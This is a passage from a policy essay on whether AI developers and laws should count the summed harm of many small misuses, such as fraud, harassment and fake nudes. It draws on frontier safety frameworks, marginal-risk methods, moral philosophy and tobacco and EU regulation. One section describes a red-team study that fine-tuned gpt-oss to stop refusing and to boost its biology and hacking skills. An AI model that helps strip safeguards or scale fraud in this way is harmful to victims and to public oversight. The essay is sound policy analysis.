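Closing one gap would rarely be enough. If California removed the words "single incident" from SB 53, the small model would still be too small for the law to cover, and the law would still leave out fraud that people commit themselves. If OpenAI ended its exemption for derived models, it would test the small model for hacking and weapons risks and find none. If OpenAI lowered its floor to $1 billion, the total harm would be large enough to count, but the company would still need a way to forecast how many people will misuse a model.

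The severity floor and the reliance on capability therefore seem the most important gaps in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's version of the novelty requirement matters least, because OpenAI accepts that a change in scale or cost can make an old harm count as new.

### An exception for hacking

OpenAI already counts the volume of attacks in one area, cybersecurity. It rates a model "High" if the model removes bottlenecks that keep people from scaling up their attacks. It warns that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model could reach this level even if skilled hackers could already carry out every attack it makes possible.

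Much the same argument could apply to fraud. Scammers are limited by the labor of answering replies, and a cheap model that does this work lets them run more of the same kinds of scams. OpenAI may think that, of the two, only cyberattacks could add up to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If so, it is treating them consistently, and fraud is left out because it falls below the minimum severity.

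OpenAI's cyber threshold is still fairly high. Its examples are a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and one that automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. The attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls with the help of commercial AI services mostly succeeded where passwords were weak and failed against better-defended targets, so his tools might not have met the threshold. In its framework for legal compliance, OpenAI places help with known methods, including campaigns against several organizations, in the lowest of three tiers. So even for cyber risks, a developer could miss a model that mainly helps unskilled attackers find easy victims.

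### What the companies leave to other programs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say their frameworks are only part of their safety work. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below its framework's threshold, and Google refers to its wider responsibility practices.

Safety frameworks can reasonably leave fraud to usage policies. A company can prohibit fraud of any size in its usage policy without deciding how much fraud would amount to a catastrophe. Investigators can also act against fraudsters without taking a useful model away from everyone else. OpenAI didn't need to find that its model had crossed a threshold before it shut out the scammers in Poipet. Fraud is also a crime whether or not AI laws cover it.

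But these programs mostly take effect after a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts protection against misuse "at scale" under external deployment. Investigators can close a fraudster's account only after he has opened it, and by then he may have found victims. Thousands of small fraudsters are also hard to find, because each may look like an ordinary customer.

It is less clear whether these programs can stop a release. Under OpenAI's written procedure for severe harms, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can't release a model rated "High" until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. This has led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. None of the three frameworks contains a similar procedure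 for a model that seems likely to double petty fraud.

A company can still hold back a model at its own discretion. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. OpenAI had no safety framework at the time, but it was worried about many people each doing modest harm. A company can also choose not to hold a model back, and competition makes delays more expensive now than in 2019.

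### When the weights are public

Usage policies become mostly ineffective when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI lists three ways to stop malicious users: training the model to refuse them, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to people the company trusts. These do little to stop a fraudster who runs the model on his own computer. The monitoring that OpenAI prefers as a safeguard against manipulation has the same weakness.

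The frameworks do consider open weights for severe risks. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should consider what people could do by fine-tuning the model. Google can accept weaker security for a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights exceed the risks. Anthropic discusses the theft of weights but sets no rules for publishing them.

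If the developer of the small model followed OpenAI's framework and wanted to publish the weights, it might fine-tune the model and retest it for skill in biology, chemistry, hacking and improving AI. The model would pass because it is bad at all of these. The developer could then publish the weights, but it would be unable to stop the fraud by closing users' accounts, because there would be none.

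## The argument for counting summed harm and the objections to it

The invented small model doubled petty fraud, and hardly any framework or law would have made its developer do anything about it. That is a fault in them only if the extra fraud should have counted. The argument that it should has four steps:

1. One release can add a very large number of small harms.
2. Together, these harms can matter as much as the harms for which developers already hold models back.
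3. The release itself adds them, so they would not all have happened anyway because of other AI models.
4. The developer should therefore count them when it decides whether and how to release the model.

A harm can count without settling the decision. A city counts the cost of a bridge and may still build it.

There is good evidence that one release can cause many small harms, the strongest being the large number of sexualized images that Grok posted. The evidence that models have increased total losses from fraud is much weaker.

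### Adding up different people's losses

Philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can be as bad as one very large harm. Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that they can. He thinks preventing enough moderate headaches would be worth one person's life.

Norcross supports this with a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a great many people losing both legs. That seems less bad than a far larger number of people losing a finger, and so on down to headaches. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from stage to stage, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the comparisons or deny that "worse than" carries over.

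He also points to speed limits. A much lower national limit would save lives, and drivers would lose mostly convenience, but few people think a government has to impose one.

American regulators make similar trade-offs when they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the small model's $2 billion in fraud is as bad as about 150 deaths. But the $13 million is a price for reducing small risks to many people, and few of us would accept it as the price of a particular person's life.

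T. M. Scanlon resists this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that equipment in a television station has fallen on a technician named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. He allows the choice to depend on how many people would be harmed when the harms are about equally serious, and leaves open whether many somewhat lesser harms, such as permanent disabilities, could together outweigh a death.

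Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He decides whether many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one by asking whether a person could permissibly save himself from one of the smaller harms instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. A man may perhaps save his own legs rather than a stranger's life, so if enough people would lose their legs, that can outweigh one death. But he may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

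Applied to the harms at issue here, the three views give roughly these results:

| Compared with one death | Norcross | Scanlon | Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people each lose $1,000 | Worse, if there are enough of them | Never worse | Never worse |
| Many people lose their life savings | Worse, with fewer people | Probably never worse | Perhaps worse, if there are enough |
| Many people suffer months of harassment | Worse, with fewer people | Perhaps worse, if it does lasting damage | Perhaps worse, if there are enough |
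| Many people die | Worse | Worse | Worse |

On Voorhoeve's view, the distribution of a loss matters a great deal. Two million people losing $1,000 each cannot outweigh a death, but if $1,000 is only the average, thousands of them may have lost everything, and those larger losses might outweigh it. Similarly, sending one insulting message to each of a million people is different from a campaign that drives a few hundred women out of their jobs.

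If a developer had to choose between preventing an epidemic and preventing fraud, Scanlon would tell it to prevent the epidemic. Developers seldom face that choice, except when assigning scarce experts. More often they have to choose between protecting fraud victims and sparing users some inconvenience. Refusing to add up harms across people then helps the victims, because the users' inconveniences can't be summed to outweigh a victim's loss.

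In the earlier example, safeguards cost 100 million users 20 cents each, or $20 million, while the model added $18 million in fraud. Someone who only adds up the losses would reject the safeguards, even if they stopped all of the fraud. On Scanlon's view, no number of 20-cent complaints can outweigh the complaint of one person who loses $2,000, so the developer should adopt the safeguards.

Scanlon allows people to go ahead with risky projects if they take reasonable precautions. Otherwise his view might seem to forbid almost everything, since nearly every useful product eventually injures somebody. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), goes further and judges many such policies by the chances each person faces beforehand. If the 9,000 fraud victims come from among the 100 million users, each user has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of losing $2,000. That is an expected loss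 of 18 cents, slightly less than the 20 cents the safeguards cost, so this method gives the same answer as adding.

But a catastrophe also looks small when its harm is averaged over everyone. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. In a world of eight billion, the average person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 80 million a year. A developer that ignores fraud because it costs each person only a few cents on average will struggle to explain why it worries about the epidemic. The epidemic matters because so many people share the risk, and the fraud matters for the same reason.

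A developer could reply that the epidemic matters because somebody would die, and death is worse than losing money. That is a good reason to put epidemics first, but not to ignore financial losses, which current rules also count. OpenAI and California both set a threshold for financial damage alongside one for deaths, and many people's modest losses can count towards it. If one cyberattack took $1,000 from each of 1.5 million people, the $1.5 billion in damage would exceed California's $1 billion threshold. If 1.5 million separate frauds took the same amount from the same people, it is hard to see why the victims should care how many criminals were involved.

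So whether small harms can together matter as much as those that already block releases depends on the size of their sum and the standard used to judge it, not on who is right about headaches. For example, the fraud from the small model is large by California's standard but small by OpenAI's.

### Losses that nobody can undo

One can accept Norcross's summing of harms and still think that permanent losses deserve extra weight. When a loss can be reversed, as when a bank refunds a theft, people can learn from their mistake and correct it. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step, because taking it gives up the chance to use what he learns.

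Suppose we give permanent losses five times the weight of recoverable ones. The catastrophe in the earlier comparison, with an expected cost of $20 million a year, then counts as much as $100 million in recoverable losses, far more than the cheap model's $18 million in fraud. But if one user in 1,000 is a fraudster, the fraud comes to $180 million and exceeds even the weighted figure. Five is an arbitrary multiple, and some people would say that human extinction deserves a far higher one, but a higher multiple only raises the amount of fraud needed to match a catastrophe.

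Some of the harm from fraud is also permanent. A man of 75 who loses his pension fund won't earn it back. If a teenager kills herself after someone threatens to publish a fake nude of her, that loss is as permanent as a death in an epidemic. If a tenth of the $18 million in losses were permanent, the same fivefold weight would raise the total to about $25 million.

OpenAI already asks whether people could repair a harm. But a developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports extra caution about open-weight models even when each harm they cause is small and repairable.

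### Whether the release adds the harm

A developer may agree that a million thefts matter and still deny that its model is to blame. It might argue that without its model, fraudsters would have used others they already had. To judge this defense, we need to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it for open-weight models:

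1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some researchers, for instance, had shown that a model could provide dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine could too.

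Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples. For one, the automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. That judgment, made in February 2024, is now out of date. In Forescout's 2026 tests, an open-weight model was one of the two best at finding and exploiting flaws.

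For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. But people could train open image models to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the result, often on a laptop or a phone. This mainly increased the number of people who could make a convincing picture.

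Marginal risk can therefore mean summed harm as well as the help that one attacker gets, since researchers can use the same six steps to compare whole populations. The Frontier Model Forum uses a narrower idea when it describes the risks that company frameworks suit best. For those risks, the model should be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Grok's image tool was probably little more effective than older ones, so it might not have met that standard.

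### How rivals' models enter company decisions

The three leading companies all let rivals' models affect how they handle their own. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

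Google considers other public models when it decides whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has few protections, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

Anthropic requires itself to explain more. If it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small share plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, both have to approve.

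Anthropic gives a serious reason for considering rivals. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This reason is much weaker for a small, cheap model, because a developer can study the dangers of frontier AI without putting a free chatbot in a phone app.

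In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company often can't tell how capable a rival's model is or what protections it has, and has a commercial interest in judging those protections to be weak. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people.

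They also list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Would-be misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

A state's hackers probably meet the first two conditions, but casual misusers often don't. Few of the booter customers who could no longer pay through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, and most of the people who used Grok to undress women had apparently never bothered to find the older tools. The existence of a rival's model is therefore a much better excuse for releasing one when the worry is a determined attacker than when it is many casual misusers.

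It is still a partial excuse. Suppose 70% of the cheap model's 10,000 fraudsters would have done just as well with a rival's model. The release then adds $5.4 million in losses, caused by the other 3,000, instead of $18 million. To find that 70%, a developer would have to learn how people choose between tools, which it can't do by comparing the models' test scores.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI compared models in this way when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

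They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. For comparison, they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", and several open-weight models from other developers.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. None of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints.

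OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

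The study is better than most because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, not just the version OpenAI was about to publish. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. They therefore probably underestimated what people could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

But they studied only biology and hacking, so OpenAI could not have learned from the results whether gpt-oss would lead to more fraud or harassment. They also focused on the larger model because it was more capable, though the smaller one, which more people can run, may matter more for summed harm. They acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. Under this method, a new model that scores no higher than existing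 ones but is far easier to run would count as adding no marginal risk, even if thousands of new fraudsters started using it.

Wallace and colleagues warn that, under their own approach, a series of open releases could raise the danger to a high level without any single release making a clear difference. Once gpt-oss is public, it becomes one of the existing models with which the next developer compares its own. They therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

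### Twenty small increases

Suppose a rule blocks any release that raises the risk of some harm by more than 10%, and 20 developers each publish a model that raises it by 5%. The result depends on what the rule compares each model with:

| Release | Risk, compared with the start | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05 times | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 1.10 times | 5% | 10.25% |
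| 10th | 1.63 times | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 2.65 times | 5% | 165% |

When each model is compared only with the previous release, none comes near the limit, even though the risk rises to about 2.65 times its original level. The second release already exceeds the limit if the comparison is with a fixed starting point.

Each release also adds more risk than the last, because it adds 5% of a growing total. From the sixteenth onward, each one adds more than 10% of the original risk by itself. A rule that would at first have stopped a model adding this much risk later allows it, because the world has become more dangerous.

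*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two starting points post-AI and pre-AI baselines, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Google even uses both, setting its danger levels against a world without generative AI but judging the remaining risk against rivals' current models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when baselines shift and companies choose different ones.

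A developer can also stay within a limit on the risk each release adds by taking smaller steps. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this need not slow the pace of change. A company that wants to publish a model with 20% more risk could publish four models in succession, each adding less than 5%. The post also notes that the total increase grows with the number of companies. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

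The problem is worse for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them once total harm gets too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release by comparison with earlier ones.

The advice to open-weight developers is somewhat inconsistent on this point. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend simplified testing and self-governance for models well below the frontier. They also warn that small increases from successive releases can compound, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. Models below the frontier are released more often than frontier models and by more companies, so their increases seem the most likely to add up. If each model gets only a light check, someone else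 has to track the total.

A fixed baseline also has problems. It blocks the second developer for adding the same amount of risk as the first, which got through because it was early. It can also make a late refusal look more useful than it is. After 19 releases the risk is already 2.53 times the original, and blocking the twentieth only keeps it from reaching 2.65. The baseline also becomes harder to measure against over time, since researchers can't easily find fraudsters who have never had access to AI.

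Defenses also change in the meantime. If better defenses at banks and phone companies cut the total risk by 60% over the same period, the final risk would be only 1.06 times the original, within the 10% limit even though 20 models had come out. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that level. Unlike a rule that only counted each model's contribution since 2021, this approach could take better defenses into account.

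A developer needs to compare its model with those already available to find out how much good withholding it would do. It also needs to compare the present risk with a fixed baseline to find out how much the risk has grown overall, and whether adding "only 5%" still justifies a release.

### When one release seems to make no difference

The twentieth developer can truthfully claim that most of the risk would remain if it withheld its model. If rivals' models were perfect substitutes, it could also claim that withholding its model would spare no victims. Philosophers have long argued about whether contributing to a harm is excusable when the harm would have happened anyway.

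In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can claim to have made no difference. If we accept both claims, nobody harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

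In another of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and what they do is plainly wrong even though none of them makes any victim noticeably worse off.

Some courts reason similarly. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each company could argue that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable.

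Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that ordinary reasoning about chances can deal with most such cases. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, and the rest have no effect on the number of chickens killed. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order should expect to cause, on average, the death of one chicken. Similarly, one more cheap model might have no effect on a police fraud unit with time to spare, or it might be the one that creates a permanent backlog. A developer that doesn't know which will happen should count its share of the expected damage.

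Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that some collective harms have no trigger. The loss of public trust in phone calls from strangers may be one such harm. Each wave of fake calls reduces that trust a little, but perhaps no single call, or even model, turns a trusting public into a distrustful one. Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that a person can still help to prevent such a harm by holding back, as long as the outcome isn't settled and could turn out badly partly because too few people held back.

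These puzzles matter less for fraud than they first appear to. In the country that loses $2 billion a year to petty fraud, a 5 percent increase means another 100,000 victims and $100 million in losses. Those victims would notice the harm, so the developer is making a difference in the ordinary sense, even without any special theory of collective harm.

The puzzles matter more when a rival's model really would serve the same people equally well. Parfit's principle then implies that the developers together act wrongly, although none of them can protect anybody by stopping alone. They should therefore act together, through an agreement or a law. Anthropic has a limited commitment of this kind for models that can automate AI research. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their overall protection or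 delay its own model. None of the three companies has made a similar promise about fraud.

### Adding up the benefits

A developer that adds up small harms should also add up small benefits. A cheap model may have an enormous number of these, such as helping a student with her essay or a shopkeeper with a letter to his landlord. Tse and colleagues list other benefits of open-weight models, which people can adapt to languages that large companies neglect, run without an internet connection, and use without sending private data to anyone.

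Suppose the cheap model is worth $5 a year to each of its 100 million users. The total benefit is then $500 million a year, nearly 28 times the $18 million the model adds in fraud. Even if one user in 1,000 were a fraudster and the losses reached $180 million, the benefit would be almost three times the losses. Email and telephones would easily pass the same test, although criminals have used both to steal a great deal of money.

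This is a strong objection to blocking cheap models, and a developer that counted summed harm would probably still release most of them. But it is a poor objection to counting summed harm, because nobody can say that the benefits exceed the harm without some estimate of both. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their six steps provide no way to weigh the benefits of open release against its risks, or to account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

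The estimate also matters when the benefits are clearly larger than the harm, because a developer can release the model with safeguards. Suppose that checking the identity of customers who send messages in bulk would cost $2 million a year and prevent a third of the fraud. If the model adds $18 million in fraud, the check prevents $6 million in losses and is well worth its cost. It isn't worth it if the model adds only $1.8 million, because the check then prevents just $600,000. The $500 million in benefits doesn't help the developer decide whether to add the check, since it is the same in both cases.

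Companies already count small gains to millions of people among the benefits of their models. Anthropic explains in its risk reports whether benefits to the world justify the risks it has identified, and Google weighs the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risks. If a company adds up small gains but considers a harm only when one person could cause a catastrophe, the comparison will almost always favor release.

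Developers should be equally consistent about substitutes. If they discount the fraud because criminals had alternatives, they should also discount the benefits to honest users who had alternatives. If 70% of fraudsters would have done as well with a rival's model, perhaps 70% of students and shopkeepers would have too. The release then adds $150 million in benefits instead of $500 million.

Finally, the benefits and the harms often go to different people. A widow who has never used a chatbot can lose her savings to a man who used one, while 100 million strangers each gain $5. Norcross would still subtract the total harm from the total benefit. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would not let the $5 gains add up to outweigh her loss, though they might count a few large benefits against it, such as a warning that sends a sick man to hospital in time. On their views, a developer needs to know how much each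 victim loses and each user gains, which dollar totals don't show.

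## Release rules that would count summed harm

A developer that agrees summed harm should count still needs a rule for using it in release decisions. Lawmakers have written comparable rules in other fields. American tobacco law judges a new product by its effect on the whole population, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million users.

### Judging a vape by everyone it affects

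Under *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, a company must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that selling its new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA's *Rules and Regulations* page explains that the standard for medicines, which must be safe and effective, doesn't apply to tobacco. For tobacco, the FDA weighs the risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including people who don't use the product. It must consider whether current tobacco users would become more or less likely to quit, and whether other people would become more or less likely to start.

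The FDA can therefore refuse a vape that does little harm to each user. If the vape got 10,000 smokers to quit but introduced 200,000 teenagers to nicotine, the harm to the teenagers might outweigh the benefit to the smokers. The company has to show that the benefit outweighs the harm, and the FDA must refuse if the evidence is lacking. The agency can also restrict how a product is sold, demand records from the company, and withdraw its permission later.

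A release decision can depend heavily on who can use the product. In May 2026, the FDA authorized four vapes from a company called Glas (FDA, 2026). *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes during a three-month study. The FDA had long required sweet flavors to show an extra benefit for adults, because those flavors appeal to children, but Glas's mango and blueberry flavors did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor. The FDA waived the requirement because it thought young people were unlikely to use these vapes, which owners have to unlock. Health groups and lawmakers condemned the decision. An AI developer might get a cheap model through a similar test by controlling who can use it, without changing the model.

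The FDA is supposed to decide each application within 180 days, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog and routine violations of that deadline. In August 2026, an appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavored products because the agency had unlawfully imposed a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). An AI regulator that had to approve every model could face a similar workload, since anyone with some technical skill can fine-tune an open-weight model into a new version.

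The test also exempts products that were on sale by February 15, 2007, including cigarettes that were already killing people, and offers an easier route to new products that are "substantially equivalent" to them. In *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), the FDA proposed a maximum nicotine level that would apply to cigarettes in general, including old brands. A category-wide rule like this is one answer to the problem of twenty small increases, because it doesn't depend on which product came first.

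Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for AI. Researchers can recruit smokers and measure how many quit, but fraudsters won't enroll in a study. *What Is Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health* (2020) also argues that the FDA's finding depends on health alone, and that costs and illicit trade are irrelevant. An AI regulator would have to compare different kinds of harm, such as stolen savings and fake nudes. Refusing a product until its maker proves a net benefit also makes more sense for nicotine than for a tool that millions of people use for honest work.

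### Duties above 45 million users

The Digital Services Act lets online services launch without permission. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the systemic risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, at least once a year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

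The duty to assess new features in advance has had at least one quick success. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. By August, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards program from the EU.

Other cases have been slower. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges and transparency failures. In January 2026, after Grok had already posted millions of sexualized images, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features.

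The Act counts the users of a service, not of a model. If 100 companies each offer the same open-weight model to a different million Europeans, the model reaches 100 million people but no company comes near the threshold. The number of users also doesn't show how many of them do harm. A high count works best as a reason to investigate, much like the reach criteria in the EU AI Act.

### Five instruments for AI

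A release rule for AI could combine several instruments, which need different data:

| Instrument | Data it needs | Who holds them | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate before release | Expected users, misuse rates, cost of an attempt, losses | Developers, banks, police | Possible, but less certain |
| Staged release | Share of early users who misuse the model | Developer | Only while the developer still hosts the model |
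| Limit on measured harm | Running estimate of total harm | Developer, banks, platforms | Can delay the next model but not recall this one |
| Duties that grow with reach | Active users | Developers, hosting companies, app makers | Works for hosting companies, not home use |
| Price or identity checks | Volume per customer, identity, payments | Developers, hosting companies, payment companies | Works for hosting companies, not home use |

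To estimate summed harm before release, a developer would start with its plans for price and distribution, which determine how many people are likely to use the model. It would then measure what an attempted scam costs with the model, look up misuse rates for its earlier models, and get loss figures from banks and police. Finally, it would subtract the harm people would have done without the model and publish the result as a range, along with its assumptions.

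For open weights, the number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of users, because a single download may serve a million customers of an app or never be used. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that people need computing power and technical skill to use a published model, and that the model has to be useful to them. A model the size of Ergo might therefore reach most of its users through a few hosting companies, which could report how many users they have. The users of a model that runs on a phone would be much harder to count.

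Staged release can replace some of these guesses with measurements. OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2 and used the time between releases to notice problems, according to the forum post *Staged release*. To measure misuse, a developer could instead release the full model to a limited number of people and investigate a random sample of accounts.

Judging an account is easier than judging a single request. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) notes that an investigator may have hundreds of queries to go on, and sometimes evidence of an actual attack. Investigators would still miss some fraudsters, and they would have to read many honest people's conversations.

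Several proposals for open weights also involve stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes release tiers tied to a risk assessment. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, combines staged releases with support for defenders. But a developer can measure misuse only while it hosts the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers filtering training data and auditing the full model two of the most important techniques for open weights, but neither would show how many people will commit fraud.

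A limit on measured harm would require a developer to act when its running estimate rises too high, perhaps by adding identity checks, removing a feature or no longer accepting new users. Such a limit would also give the developer a reason not to find misuse. AI Snake Oil makes this point about testing, since a company that builds a powerful attack with its own model may have to admit that it can't prevent one. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample of accounts.

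Duties that grow with reach would spare small developers. A company with 10,000 users might only have to answer complaints, while one with 50 million would have to pay for audits and publish its misuse rate. For open-weight models, the duties could fall on the companies that host them. AI Snake Oil recommends monitoring and reporting standards for anyone who hosts a model, open or closed.

Per-message fees and identity checks target bulk use. A fee of 10 cents for each message above a free allowance would make the furniture scam, worth 7 cents an attempt, unprofitable, but it wouldn't stop fraud worth $2 an attempt. An honest company sending 100,000 personalized letters would pay about $10,000. Checking the identity of heavy users is cheaper for honest companies. It would catch a lone operator who sends 9 million messages, but it could miss a fraudster who sends 1,000 a year, fewer than three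 a day.

Bulk use is also hard to spot in a provider's total traffic. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a campaign to copy a model's abilities that involved more than 3 million exchanges, while OpenAI alone was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. At that rate, the 10 million messages that the 10,000 hypothetical fraudsters send in a year would equal about seven minutes of traffic.

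### One model under a two-part rule

Suppose a regulator adopts a rule with two parts. First, the model must not bring any person or small team significantly closer to causing a catastrophe. Second, the developer must estimate the summed harm as a range and compare it with a limit of $50 million a year. If the whole range is below the limit, the developer can release the model. If the limit falls inside the range, the developer can release the model only in ways it can reverse, and must measure misuse before going further. If the whole range is above the limit, the developer must add safeguards before releasing the model.

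In the earlier example, each fraudster using the cheap model adds $1,800 in losses a year. Here we also assume that no rival's model would have served them as well. The model easily passes the first part, even after testers fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible.

As a hosted service, the model would have 100 million users. With the same range of misuse rates, it would add between $1.8 million and $180 million of harm a year. The limit falls within this range, so the developer starts with a million users.

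After three months, the developer investigates 100,000 accounts at random and finds ten fraudsters. Tests with planted accounts have shown that its investigators recognize about half, so the true number is probably around 20, but it could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 by chance. For 100 million users, that means between $17 million and $66 million of fraud a year. An identity check that prevents a third of the fraud would lower this to between $12 million and $44 million, which is below the limit. The developer adds the check and opens the service to everyone.

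Now suppose the developer wants to publish the weights instead. It expects only 20 million users, but five times the misuse rate, because nobody can ban fraudsters who run their own copies. These differences cancel out, and the initial estimate is again $1.8 million to $180 million:

| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uplift for one person or team | No | No |
| Users | 100 million | 20 million |
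| Estimate before release | $1.8–180 million | $1.8–180 million |
| Estimate after the hosted trial | $17–66 million | $17–66 million |
| With identity checks | $12–44 million | No way to enforce them |
| Decision | Release with checks | Keep the weights private for now |

A rule with only an uplift threshold would have let the developer release both versions immediately. The two-part rule leads to different decisions from the same estimates, because the developer can correct a mistake after launching the hosted service but not after releasing the weights.

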